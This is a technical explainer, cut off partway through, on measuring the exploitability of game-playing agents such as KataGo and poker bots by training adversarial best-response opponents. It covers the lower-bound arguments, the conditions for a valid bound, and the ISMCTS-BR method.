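# Reinforcement-learned best responses as lower bounds on exploitability in large games

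## Exploitability and best responses

The exploitability of a game-playing agent is the average amount per game that an ideal opponent could win from it, beyond the result of perfect play on both sides. It is a worst-case measure because it depends only on the opponent best suited to beating the agent. Computers can calculate it exactly in small games, but not in games as large as Go or no-limit poker. For large games, researchers freeze the agent, train a second agent to beat it, and report how much the second agent wins. Here the frozen agent is the *victim* and the second agent is the *exploiter*, which many papers call an "adversary" or "adversarial policy".

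### Strategies, values and equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Chess, Go and two-player ("heads-up") poker are examples. A player's *information state* is everything that player has observed so far. In poker it includes the player's own cards, the face-up cards and the betting, but not the opponent's cards. In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so both players have the same information. A *strategy*, called a *policy* in machine learning, assigns a probability to each legal action at each information state. The seats often differ (Black moves first in Go), so an agent needs a strategy for each. We write the victim as a pair $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$, where $\pi_1$ is its strategy for the first seat and $\pi_2$ for the second.

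Let $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected payoff to seat 1, averaged over the deal of the cards and any randomness in the two strategies. Seat 2 then expects $u_2 = -u_1$. The *game value* is

$$v = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The first expression is the most that seat 1 can guarantee itself against any opponent, and the second is the least that seat 2 can limit seat 1 to. The two are equal in two-player zero-sum games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy expects at least the game value whatever the opponent does.

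The value of a game need not be zero. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) report in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that 3x3 Dark Hex, a small board game in which players cannot see each other's moves, has a value of 1 for the first player, which means a certain win with optimal play. An opponent that moves first in this game and beats a victim every time has therefore exposed no weakness in the victim.

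### Exploitability and NashConv

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most possible against a given fixed opponent. Against the victim's second-seat strategy it is

$$b_1(\pi_2) \in \arg\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2),$$

and $b_2(\pi_1)$ is its counterpart for the other seat. Exploitability is what the best response earns beyond the game value, averaged over the two seats. Seat 1 is worth $v$ and seat 2 is worth $-v$, so

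$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[u_1(b_1(\pi_2),\pi_2) - v\big] + \big[u_2(\pi_1,b_2(\pi_1)) + v\big]\Big).$$

The two values cancel, which leaves

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(u_1(b_1(\pi_2),\pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1,b_2(\pi_1))\Big).$$

Nobody can compute the value $v$ of a large poker game. But Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) point out in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that a pair of games with the seats exchanged is worth zero to each side. Exploitability can therefore be calculated from the best responses in both seats, without knowing $v$.

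*NashConv* is the sum, over both players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues) measures each gain from what the player already earns when the victim plays both seats, $u_i(\pi)$. An earlier version of that paper (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measures it from the game value, which is $v$ for one player and $-v$ for the other. The individual gains can differ between the two versions, but the total does not, because both pairs of baselines sum to zero. NashConv is therefore $u_1(b_1(\pi_2),\pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1,b_2(\pi_1))$, which is twice the exploitability. However, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) treats NashConv in two-player games as exploitability without halving it, so readers need to check which convention each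 paper uses before comparing figures.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a loss scores -1, a tie scores 0, and the game value is zero. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, in both seats. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock in half the games and loses to scissors in a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Always playing rock averages $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, and always playing scissors averages $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$. No mixture of the three can score higher than the best of them, so always playing paper is the best response. The victim's exploitability is 0.25 and its NashConv is 0.5. A victim that always played rock would have an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and one that played each move a third of the time would have an exploitability of 0.

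### Why match results are a different thing

If the same victim plays a tournament against one opponent that always plays scissors and another that always plays rock, it wins 0.25 per game on average against the first and breaks even with the second, so it finishes unbeaten. Tournament results like these can understate exploitability, which is a maximum over all possible opponents, including those not in the tournament.

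Adding opponents and ranking them by results does not fix this, because results need not be transitive. A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The Elo rating, the usual summary of match results, gives each player a single number for predicting who will win, so it cannot represent such a cycle. Elo can also mislead when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a case in which C beats both A and B more often than not, A beats only B, and Elo rates A and C the same.

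*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found such cycles in games played online in 2020, mostly in the middle of the rating range and less towards the top. Very strong agents can still be vulnerable to unusual opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an exploiter that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, a Go program stronger than human professionals.

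Poker programs show the same gap between match results and worst-case performance. Johanson and colleagues calculated that the top-ranked program in limit hold'em at the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition was exploitable for 300 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. A program it had beaten by only 3 thousandths per game was exploitable for 135 thousandths.

Exploitability does not reflect how hard an agent's weaknesses are to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, since an ideal opponent beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the winning line. The measure is still useful because no opponent can do better than break even, over both seats, against an agent with zero exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues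 add that in complex games even an agent with low but nonzero exploitability tends to win reliably in practice.

### Computing a best response exactly

When a game is small enough, an exact best response can be computed in one pass over the *game tree*, which contains every way the game can go. Johanson and colleagues describe the standard computation for a game with hidden cards. It works down from the start of the game through the exploiter's information states, keeping a probability for each hand the victim might hold. Each is the chance that the deal and the victim's own strategy would have led to this point. At each end of the game, it adds up the possible payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. Then it works back up, adding the values of the branches where chance or the victim moves and keeping the action with the highest value where the exploiter moves. The value at the top is what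 the best response earns, and the kept actions are the best response. Since the computation keeps a single action at each of the exploiter's information states, a best response never needs to randomize.

The pass visits every game state once, which limits the size of game it can handle. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast implementations for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states, including Dark Hex and a form of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, and got each answer in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, is far larger, with $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information states (Johanson, 2013, *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*). A plain pass would take about ten years at three billion game states per second.

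Johanson and colleagues nevertheless completed the computation in 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. They saved the most time by traversing only the public events, which are the bets and the face-up cards. Because the victim cannot see the exploiter's hand, they could calculate the victim's probabilities once at each point and use them for every hand the exploiter might hold, up to 1,326 in all. They estimate that this made the computation about 110 times faster. They also treated deals that differ only in the naming of suits as the same deal, which shrank the tree by a further factor of about 21.

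Savings of that order are too small to help with larger games. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet almost any whole number of dollars up to their entire stack, and Johanson counts $6.4 \times 10^{161}$ information states in the version that the poker competition adopted in 2010. Go has approximately $10^{172}$ possible states. Size still limits recent work. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability for its mid-sized games but only head-to-head results for the large ones.

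### Freezing the victim

Every method for large games depends on holding the victim's strategy fixed. A game between two learning players is awkward to analyze because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. When the victim's strategy is fixed, only the other player has decisions to make, and the victim becomes part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards.

In symbols, let $P(s' \mid s, a, a')$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the exploiter takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $a'$. With the victim's strategy $\pi_2$ fixed, averaging over its actions gives

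$$P^{\pi_2}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a'} \pi_2(a' \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, a'),$$

and the same averaging turns the payoffs into a reward that depends only on the exploiter's action. Bighashdel and colleagues write the reduction this way, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, use the same one for simulated robots that wrestle and defend goals. The result is a *Markov decision process*, the standard description of a single agent acting in an uncertain environment, and an optimal strategy in it is exactly a best response to the victim. For the rock-paper-scissors victim above, the process is a machine with three levers that pay 0, 0.25 and −0.25 on average, and the exploiter has only to find the good one.

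When the game has hidden information, the average must cover the hands the victim might hold as well as its actions, because the exploiter cannot see the victim's cards. If the exploiter has *perfect recall*, meaning it forgets nothing it has observed or done, its information state contains everything it could use to infer what is hidden, and can serve as the state of the decision process.

The reduction holds only while the victim stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it for deployment. They also explain that the exploiter has to learn by playing even when the rules of the game are fully known, because the transition probabilities depend on the victim's strategy, which the exploiter can sample but not inspect. In a large game, this learning will usually stop short of the true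 best response, so the amount the exploiter wins is only a lower bound on exploitability.

### The learning methods

*Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods for problems of this kind. An agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its strategy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In games the reward often comes only at the end, as a win or a loss. If there are few states, the agent can keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state, and repeated updates bring these estimates to the correct values. In large games a neural network replaces the table, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to reach the optimum.

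*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, is a widely used method that adjusts the network's action probabilities directly. Its main concern is to keep any one update from moving the strategy too far. Let $r$ be the probability of an action under the new strategy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) sets out the quantity to maximize, averaged over the recorded actions:

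$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function keeps $r$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20 percent more likely, increasing its probability further brings no gain in that update.

Many of the victims that researchers test were trained by *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing against itself or its own earlier versions. Idealized forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, but practical forms may not. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that learns to beat its current self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Even a very strong self-play agent has practiced against only a narrow range of opponents, and an exploiter can play quite differently from them.

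*Monte Carlo tree search* chooses a move by looking ahead. In programs such as KataGo and DeepMind's AlphaZero, it uses a neural network with two outputs. The *policy head* assigns each move a probability, and the *value head* estimates the chance of winning from a position. As Wang and colleagues describe it, each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path down a tree of continuations, preferring moves that have scored well so far or that have a high policy probability and have seldom been tried. When the search reaches a new position, it uses the value head's estimate to update the averages along the path. After a set number of simulations, called the agent's *visits*, the agent picks a move, usually one the search has explored heavily. Self-play training then adjusts the policy head to match the outcome of the search and the value head to predict the winner. More visits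 usually mean stronger play, and an agent without search plays directly from its policy head. During self-play, the search can use the agent's own policy head to predict the other side's moves because both sides are the same agent, whereas an exploiter's search has to predict the moves of a different agent, the victim.

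## Why a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound

Exploitability is a maximum over every strategy an opponent could play. A trained exploiter plays one of those strategies, so its average winnings can equal the maximum but never exceed it.

In symbols, let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be any strategies for the first and second seats. By definition, neither can earn more than the best response in its seat:

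$$u_1(\beta_1,\pi_2) \le u_1(b_1(\pi_2),\pi_2), \qquad u_2(\pi_1,\beta_2) \le u_2(\pi_1,b_2(\pi_1)).$$

Averaging the two inequalities gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(u_1(\beta_1,\pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1,\beta_2)\Big) \le \text{expl}(\pi).$$

The two sides are equal only if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are themselves best responses.

Against the rock-paper-scissors victim that plays rock half the time, paper earns 0.25 per game and rock earns 0. An exploiter that plays paper 80 percent of the time and rock 20 percent therefore earns $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.20$, while the best response earns 0.25. Someone who saw only the exploiter's result would know that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.20, but not how much higher it is.

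The argument holds however the exploiter was produced. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) applies it to a poker exploiter that involves no training. The exploiter, called *local best response*, looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. The assumption is crude, but the exploiter still plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than the victim's worst-case opponent would.

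For the same reason, researchers can try several exploiters and keep the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with up to thousands of agents, trains three exploiters by different methods to estimate how much one agent could gain by abandoning the strategy that all the others follow. It reports the highest gain as a lower bound.

Lower bounds for the same victim can differ widely. Lisý and Bowling tested a no-limit poker program that had planned for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and go all in. Limited to those actions, the local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A full best response with the same four actions won 90, and the local best response won 2,403 when it could choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds. All three figures are valid lower bounds on the program's exploitability, but the first two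 add no information once the third is known.

### Conditions for a valid bound

The inequality compares strategies in one game against one fixed victim. It does not apply if the exploiter has information a player would not have, if the victim or the rules change, or if the reported winnings are not true averages.

An exploiter is allowed to know the victim's entire strategy, because the definition of a best response assumes that knowledge, but it must not know the victim's hidden cards or the outcomes of the victim's random choices. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that saw the victim's move before choosing its own would win every game, earning 1 even against a victim that plays each move a third of the time, whose exploitability is 0. Timbers and colleagues avoid the equivalent mistake in poker by having the exploiter's search sample hands the victim might hold instead of using the victim's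 actual hand. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) deals with the same issue in games where both players move at once. Its best-response program processes the two moves one after the other, but leaves the first player's move out of the second player's information state.

The exploiter can also gain information from the victim's random draws. Some poker programs use randomness to choose how to treat a bet size they were not designed for, which makes their exact action probabilities hard to obtain. Lisý and Bowling suggest estimating the probabilities from repeated samples and then drawing an independent sample for the action the victim takes. If the victim reused one of the earlier samples, the exploiter would have advance information about the action.

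The lower bound also requires the victim to stay the same throughout the measured games. Suppose a victim that is still learning plays only rock in the first half of a match and plays each move with probability 1/3 in the second half. An opponent that always plays paper averages 0.5 over the match, but the victim's exploitability at the end is 0.

Changing how much a victim searches makes it a different agent. The first exploiter that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, but only 15 percent once KataGo used eight visits per move. Its win rate rose back to 88 percent when it used a search that took more compute and simulated KataGo's own search at every step. A reconstructed victim may also differ from the original. Timbers and colleagues won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reproduction of the poker program Slumbot,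 which they built with data files from its author. That figure is a lower bound on the reproduction's exploitability, and it applies to the original only to the extent that the two play alike.

These requirements apply to the games used to calculate the reported figure, not to the exploiter's training. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a Go agent, their exploiter's search modelled the victim as playing directly from its policy head, although the real victim ran 800 simulations per move. A wrong model of the victim can weaken an exploiter, but its winnings against the real victim still give a valid bound.

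The bound also depends on the rules used, especially in Go. Computer Go programs usually score the board as it stands when both players pass, whereas human players first agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Timbers and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found exploits that depend on this difference. The victim passes in a position that would be a win under human scoring but is a loss under computer scoring. Some readers suspected that KataGo was following human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for human-style play, and that no other scoring rules were more common in its training. Their result is therefore a valid bound under computer scoring, but not under human scoring.

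The inequality concerns expected payoffs, but researchers observe only averages over a limited number of games, so a reported bound needs a margin for sampling error. For example, against a rock-paper-scissors victim that plays each move a third of the time, every opponent has expected winnings of zero but a 42 percent chance of being ahead after ten games. Treating that lead as a bound would imply a weakness that does not exist. The bound must also be based on the payoffs of the game itself, not on the winnings predicted by the exploiter's value head or on training rewards that include any bonus rewards for intermediate steps.

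### The copy of the victim as a floor

An opponent that copies the victim gives a lower bound of zero without any training. It earns $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ in the first seat and $u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ in the second, and these sum to zero. Exploitability is therefore never negative, and a trained exploiter improves on this bound only if its result is above zero.

In a game where a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and there are no draws, an exploiter that plays each seat equally often and wins a fraction $w$ of its games earns $2w - 1$ per game on average. This is positive only if the exploiter wins more than half its games. A win rate of 47 percent, for example, gives a bound of −0.06, which is weaker than the bound of 0 from playing the victim against a copy of itself.

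An exploiter that wins less than half its games can still reveal a weakness. Wang and colleagues' second exploiter won 47 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that had trained on positions from their earlier attack. It also won 6.1 percent against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two strong Go programs that it had not trained against. Amateurs beat this exploiter, so a strong program should almost never lose to it, and losing even a few percent of games suggests a specific flaw.

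The same flaw can also produce win rates on both sides of 50 percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defense, then trained one more exploiter against it. The exploiter won 59 percent of games when the victim used 4,096 visits, which gives a bound of 0.18. When the victim used 65,536 visits, the exploiter won 42 percent and the bound fell below zero, even though the longer search had only made the flaw harder to exploit and had not removed it.

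A combined strategy can sometimes get a positive bound from such a flaw. Suppose one in ten games between the victim and its copy reaches a position from which the copy wins half the time but the exploiter would win 90 percent. An opponent that copies the victim and switches to the exploiter's play in that position wins $50 + 0.1 \times 40 = 54$ percent of its games, which gives a bound of 0.08. This does not work if the victim's ordinary play never leads to such positions, since the opponent may then have to play badly to reach them.

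The floor also provides a check on the exploiter. Holeček and Lisý flag any result in which the exploiter earns less than the victim's own strategy would have earned in its place. They take this as a sign that the exploiter's training fell short, not that the victim is unexploitable. None of their main results, which use the best of ten exploiters for each seat, failed the check. When they averaged over the ten exploiters instead, one of 30 results failed.

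### Why two lower bounds cannot rank two agents

Suppose agent A has an exploitability of 0.30 and its exploiter wins 0.25, while agent B has an exploitability of 0.60 and its exploiter wins only 0.10. B looks safer than A, although it is twice as exploitable. The two results can't rule this out, because a lower bound doesn't limit how much higher the true value could be. To rank the agents, researchers would need an upper bound for one of them. If an exact calculation instead showed that B's exploitability was 0.20, A's lower bound of 0.25 would show that A is more exploitable.

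Timbers and colleagues ranked two Go agents this way. One followed the original AlphaZero method, and the other used a different training target for the value head. They concluded that the standard agent was less exploitable because their exploiters won about 20 percent of games against it and about 40 percent against the variant. Both win rates are below half, so neither gives a lower bound on exploitability better than the trivial bound of zero.

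The same paper contains better evidence about the standard agent, which lost to the variant in about 77 percent of their direct games. Since the variant is a legal opponent, the standard agent's exploitability is at least 0.53 if the agents split those games evenly between Black and White. These experiments establish no bound above zero for the variant. They therefore don't support ranking the variant as more exploitable, though they don't prove that the standard agent is more exploitable either.

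A common precaution is to give every victim's exploiter the same training budget. *NashPG* (2025) trains a new PPO exploiter for 10,000 updates against each saved version of a victim. Holeček and Lisý train ten PPO exploiters per seat for 3,000 steps each, and they warn readers to compare the results only with others obtained on the same budget. An equal budget keeps a victim from looking worse just because its exploiter trained for longer. It also lets the results measure how much a particular learner can win with a particular amount of training.

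Equal budgets do not ensure that the exploiters come equally close to the best response. Agents A and B above could have faced exploiters with identical budgets, and B's weakness could have been harder for that kind of exploiter to find. Results from Lisý and Bowling show how much can depend on the choice of exploiter. Lisý and Bowling ran the local best response with the same settings against Slumbot and Act1, which had placed second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives the exploiter's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

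| Actions open to the exploiter | Rounds in which it uses them | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 522 | 407 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All four | 763 | 2,429 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all in | Last two | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Act1 looks three times as exploitable as Slumbot in the second row and less exploitable in the other three. Against Slumbot, the exploiter won less in the last row than in the row above, even though it had more bet sizes to choose from. A true best response would never win less with more options, but the local best response is greedy and sometimes bets too much too early. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable program in their experiments. The table supports this only in that their best attack on Act1 won less than their best attack on Slumbot.

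Rankings can be steadier than this. Holeček and Lisý ranked five training methods in two large games, first by the best of their ten exploiters and then by the average. The two rankings agreed at every stage of training on which method looked least exploitable. In Battleship, one of the two games, two neighboring methods swapped places between the rankings at each stage, but the differences between them were well within the margin of error. This agreement makes it less likely that a few lucky runs decided the ranking. But all ten exploiters used the same learning algorithm, so they could all miss the same weaknesses.

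The same caution applies to one agent at different stages of training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters won about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones, so Solly had become harder for that kind of exploiter to beat. Its exploitability probably fell too, but a drop in the lower bound does not prove that it did.

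### Deterministic agents and the cost of finding an exploit

In some games, even the exact value of exploitability carries little information. If the victim and the game are both deterministic, a best response gets the same result every time it plays from a given seat. In chess, that result is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Exploitability is the average over the two seats and cannot be negative, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. In Go, under rules that prevent draws, it can only be 0 or 1.

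An opponent that has won once from each seat against such a victim can replay the same moves and win every time, which proves that exploitability is 1. Perfect play is out of reach in games as complex as Go, so almost any deterministic Go program probably has a losing line. The exact measure would then give nearly all of them the same score. Real programs often search with some randomness, which allows values in between, but slight randomness will keep exploitability close to one of these few values.

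These programs, such as a strong chess agent and one that always resigns, differ in how hard the losing line is to find. Timbers and colleagues measured this difference in Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two betting rounds that is small enough for exact calculation. One of their victims always folds and has an exploitability of 1. The other comes from seven iterations of CFR+, an algorithm that moves toward an equilibrium by repeatedly shifting each decision toward the actions that would have done better. After so few iterations, its exploitability is still 1.01, but the exploiter's learning curves against the two victims are very different. The exploiter only has to learn to bet to beat the victim that always folds, while the CFR+ strategy is more complex and harder to learn to beat.

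Tseng and colleagues define a Go agent's *training-compute robustness* as the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats it at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the agent. This minimum is taken over all possible training methods, so researchers can only bound it from above. A successful exploit shows that a certain amount of computation is enough, but it does not rule out a method that needs less.

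A copy of the victim wins half its games against the original, so reaching a 50% win rate trivially requires no more computation than training the victim did. For a related reason, Wang and colleagues track how much computation their attacks use. Anyone could beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program for longer, but that would not reveal a specific flaw.

Training compute can distinguish exploits with similar win rates. Wang and colleagues' first exploiter, which tricked KataGo into passing too early, took 20 days to train on a single V100 GPU. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 of its games. Their next training run needed the equivalent of 164 days on the same GPU before it could beat the KataGo network at one visit per move, according to Tseng and colleagues. The final exploiter from that run won every game against the patched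 KataGo playing without search, much as the first exploiter had against the original.

Upper bounds on the effort needed to exploit an agent cannot rank agents any better than lower bounds on exploitability can. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defense, in which the exploiters trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth victims did relatively poorly, so those victims looked unusually robust. The exploiter trained against the ninth victim then beat all the earlier victims too, even when those victims searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three victims had looked robust only because their exploiters got stuck during training.

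## Best responses found by tree search: ISMCTS-BR

Timbers and colleagues introduced ISMCTS-BR (information set Monte Carlo tree search best response), a general method for training an exploiter with tree search. It combines local best response, which works only in poker, with AlphaZero's pairing of tree search and a neural network. Since it needs no poker-specific knowledge, it can also attack agents in Go, chess and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive they usually cannot see.

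### What it takes from local best response

Lisý and Bowling's local best response, like an exact best-response computation, keeps a probability for each hand the victim might hold and updates it after each of their actions. It calculates its chance of winning by going through every possible combination of the cards still to come.

These probabilities let it put a value on each bet. Let $f$ be the chance that the victim folds to a bet of size $a$, and let $w$ be the exploiter's chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. Let $B$ be the pot and $m$ the amount the exploiter must add to match the victim's last bet. If folding counts as zero, the bet is worth

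$$U(a) = fB + (1-f)\big[w(B+a) - (1-w)(m+a)\big].$$

Suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is no bet to match, and the exploiter would win 40 percent of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is then worth 40 chips. If a bet of 100 makes the victim fold 60 percent of the time, and the exploiter beats the hands that call 25 percent of the time, the bet is worth $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times (0.25 \times 200 - 0.75 \times 100) = 50$ chips, so the exploiter bets.

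The assumption that nobody bets again lets the exploiter value positions it does not search, but it has no obvious counterpart in a game like Go. Timbers and colleagues replaced this assumption with a value network trained in games against the victim, and replaced the one-action look-ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. They kept the probabilities over the victim's hidden cards.

### How the exploiter chooses a move

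Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search starts every simulation from the current position, but a poker player does not know the full position. Information set Monte Carlo tree search instead starts simulations from different possible positions. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) gives the example of a player who holds the King and knows only that the opponent has the Queen or the Jack. Each simulation picks one of the two cards and plays on as if the opponent held it. Because the player has the same information in both cases, the search keeps a single set of statistics for them and cannot choose one action against a Queen and another against a Jack.

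ISMCTS-BR runs a fixed number of simulations for each decision. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a hidden state, such as the victim's hand, according to its probability given everything the exploiter has observed.
2. Play forward from there. At the exploiter's turns, take the action with the highest search score. At the victim's turns, draw an action from the victim's own strategy, given the hand from step 1.
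3. Stop at the end of the game or at the first information state that is not yet in the search tree. Take the actual payoff in the first case and the value head's estimate in the second.
4. Update the average result and the visit count of each action the exploiter took along the path.

The search score in step 2 comes from AlphaZero. In its usual form it is

$$Q(s,a) + k\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

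Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ at information state $s$, and $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the exploiter's policy head gives the action. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to the information state, and $k$ sets how much the search explores. Each action gets a bonus that shrinks as the search tries it more often. After the last simulation, the exploiter chooses its move from the visit counts.

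In Go and chess nothing is hidden, so step 1 always returns the actual position. The search is then the same as AlphaZero's, except that the victim's moves come from the victim's own strategy.

### Why the hidden state must come from the true posterior

Step 1 relies on Bayes' rule. Let $h$ be one full history of the game, hidden cards included, that fits the exploiter's information state $s$. Let $d(h)$ be the probability of the deal in that history, and let $\rho(h)$ be the product of the victim's probabilities for the actions it took. Then

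$$\Pr(h \mid s) = \frac{d(h)\,\rho(h)}{\sum_{h' \in s} d(h')\,\rho(h')}.$$

The exploiter's own action probabilities do not appear. They are the same for every history in $s$, so they cancel.

The three-card game shows what goes wrong with other probabilities. Suppose each player has put in one chip, the exploiter holds the Queen, and the victim bets one more chip. The victim always bets with the King and bets with the Jack a fifth of the time. The King and the Jack were equally likely at the deal, so after the bet the probability of the King is $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 5/6$. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, for an average of $-1.33$ chips. Folding loses only one chip, so the exploiter should fold.

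A search that drew the two cards equally often would estimate the value of calling as 0 and would call, losing an extra third of a chip each time. More simulations would only make the estimate of this wrong value more precise. Timbers and colleagues note that standard information set search has this problem. It can beat basic agents, but because it does not draw from the true posterior, it does not converge to the exact best response however long it runs.

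The correction is needed only at the start of each simulation. After that, the simulation samples the victim's actions from its real strategy, so each hand appears later in the tree with the correct frequency.

The exact posterior also limits where the method works, because the exploiter has to list every hidden state that fits its observations and find out how the victim would have acted in each. This is manageable in hold'em, where the list has at most 1,326 hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the roughly $10^{33}$ possible arrangements are too many to list. Timbers and colleagues restrict the method to games in which the list fits in memory. They suggest that a model that generates plausible actions for the victim, or a planning algorithm designed for uncertain outcomes, might remove the restriction.

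The exploiter also needs the victim's action probabilities, including for hands the victim does not hold. If the victim outputs only a chosen action, the researchers can estimate these probabilities by querying it repeatedly or training a network to imitate it. The network can also replace a slow victim in the search. Either approximation makes the search less accurate but leaves the lower bound valid.

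### Training the network

The search depends on the exploiter's network, which starts out knowing nothing about the victim. The exploiter plays full games against the fixed victim and records three things at each of its decisions: the information state, the fraction of visits $q(a)$ that each action received, and the game's eventual payoff $z$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

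$$L(\theta) = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a q(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the value head's estimate $v$ toward the actual payoff. The second moves the policy head's probabilities $p(a)$ toward the visit fractions, so that the next search starts from roughly where this one ended. The third penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In the three-card example, most visits would go to folding, and the policy head would learn to give folding a high probability from the start of the search. The exploiter then plays more games with the improved network, and the cycle repeats.

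The network takes the exploiter's information state as input rather than the full history, so its value estimate averages over the hands the victim might hold. The exploiter needs this average to choose an action.

Timbers and colleagues trained each exploiter for 100,000 steps, an eighth of the 800,000 in the original AlphaZero work. Each step used 2,048 examples, or about 205 million in total. An experiment used roughly 128 TPUv4 chips, Google's processors for neural networks, to play the games and four older TPUv2 chips to update the network. The game-playing chips received new weights every 500 steps.

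Most of the reported results are averages over the last five versions of the network. Every version plays legally, so the average is a valid lower bound. Choosing the best of the five and measuring it again on new games might have given a higher bound.

### Two AlphaZero agents in Go

The Go experiment had two victims, both AlphaZero-style agents running 800 simulations per move. The standard agent's value head learned to predict the game's final result, while the variant, TD25, had a value head that learned to match the agent's own estimate from 25 steps later.

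The standard agent was 207 Elo points weaker than TD25 in direct games, but ISMCTS-BR won only about 20 percent of games against the standard agent, compared with about 40 percent against TD25. Timbers and colleagues warned that developers who compared the two agents only by playing them against each other would choose TD25 and could deploy the more exploitable agent. The warning is sensible in general, although these win rates cannot establish which of the two agents is more exploitable.

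The exploiter's search simulated the victim's moves using only the victim's policy head, which took one network evaluation per move instead of the 800 needed for the victim's full search. Wang and colleagues point out that this shortcut underestimates a victim that searches. If the policy head would fall for a trap that the full search would avoid, the exploiter's simulations wrongly predict a win. Training can correct some of this error, because the exploiter's value head learns from games against the real victim. However, the simulated replies are still wrong, so some of the exploiter's planning is too.

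The strength of these victims is uncertain because they are private to their developers and have no record against human players. Wang and colleagues estimated the standard agent's strength from its results against other programs. Its results against GnuGo, a much weaker program, placed it among roughly the top 300 human players. Its results against Pachi, another open-source program, placed it either around the top 100 or close to the best player in the world, depending on how much Pachi searched. A chain of results through earlier DeepMind programs led to an estimate slightly above the champion Lee Sedol. These estimates rely on very large rating gaps and assume that Elo ratings are transitive, but even the lowest would make the agent a very strong player.

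### Raising the victim's search in stages

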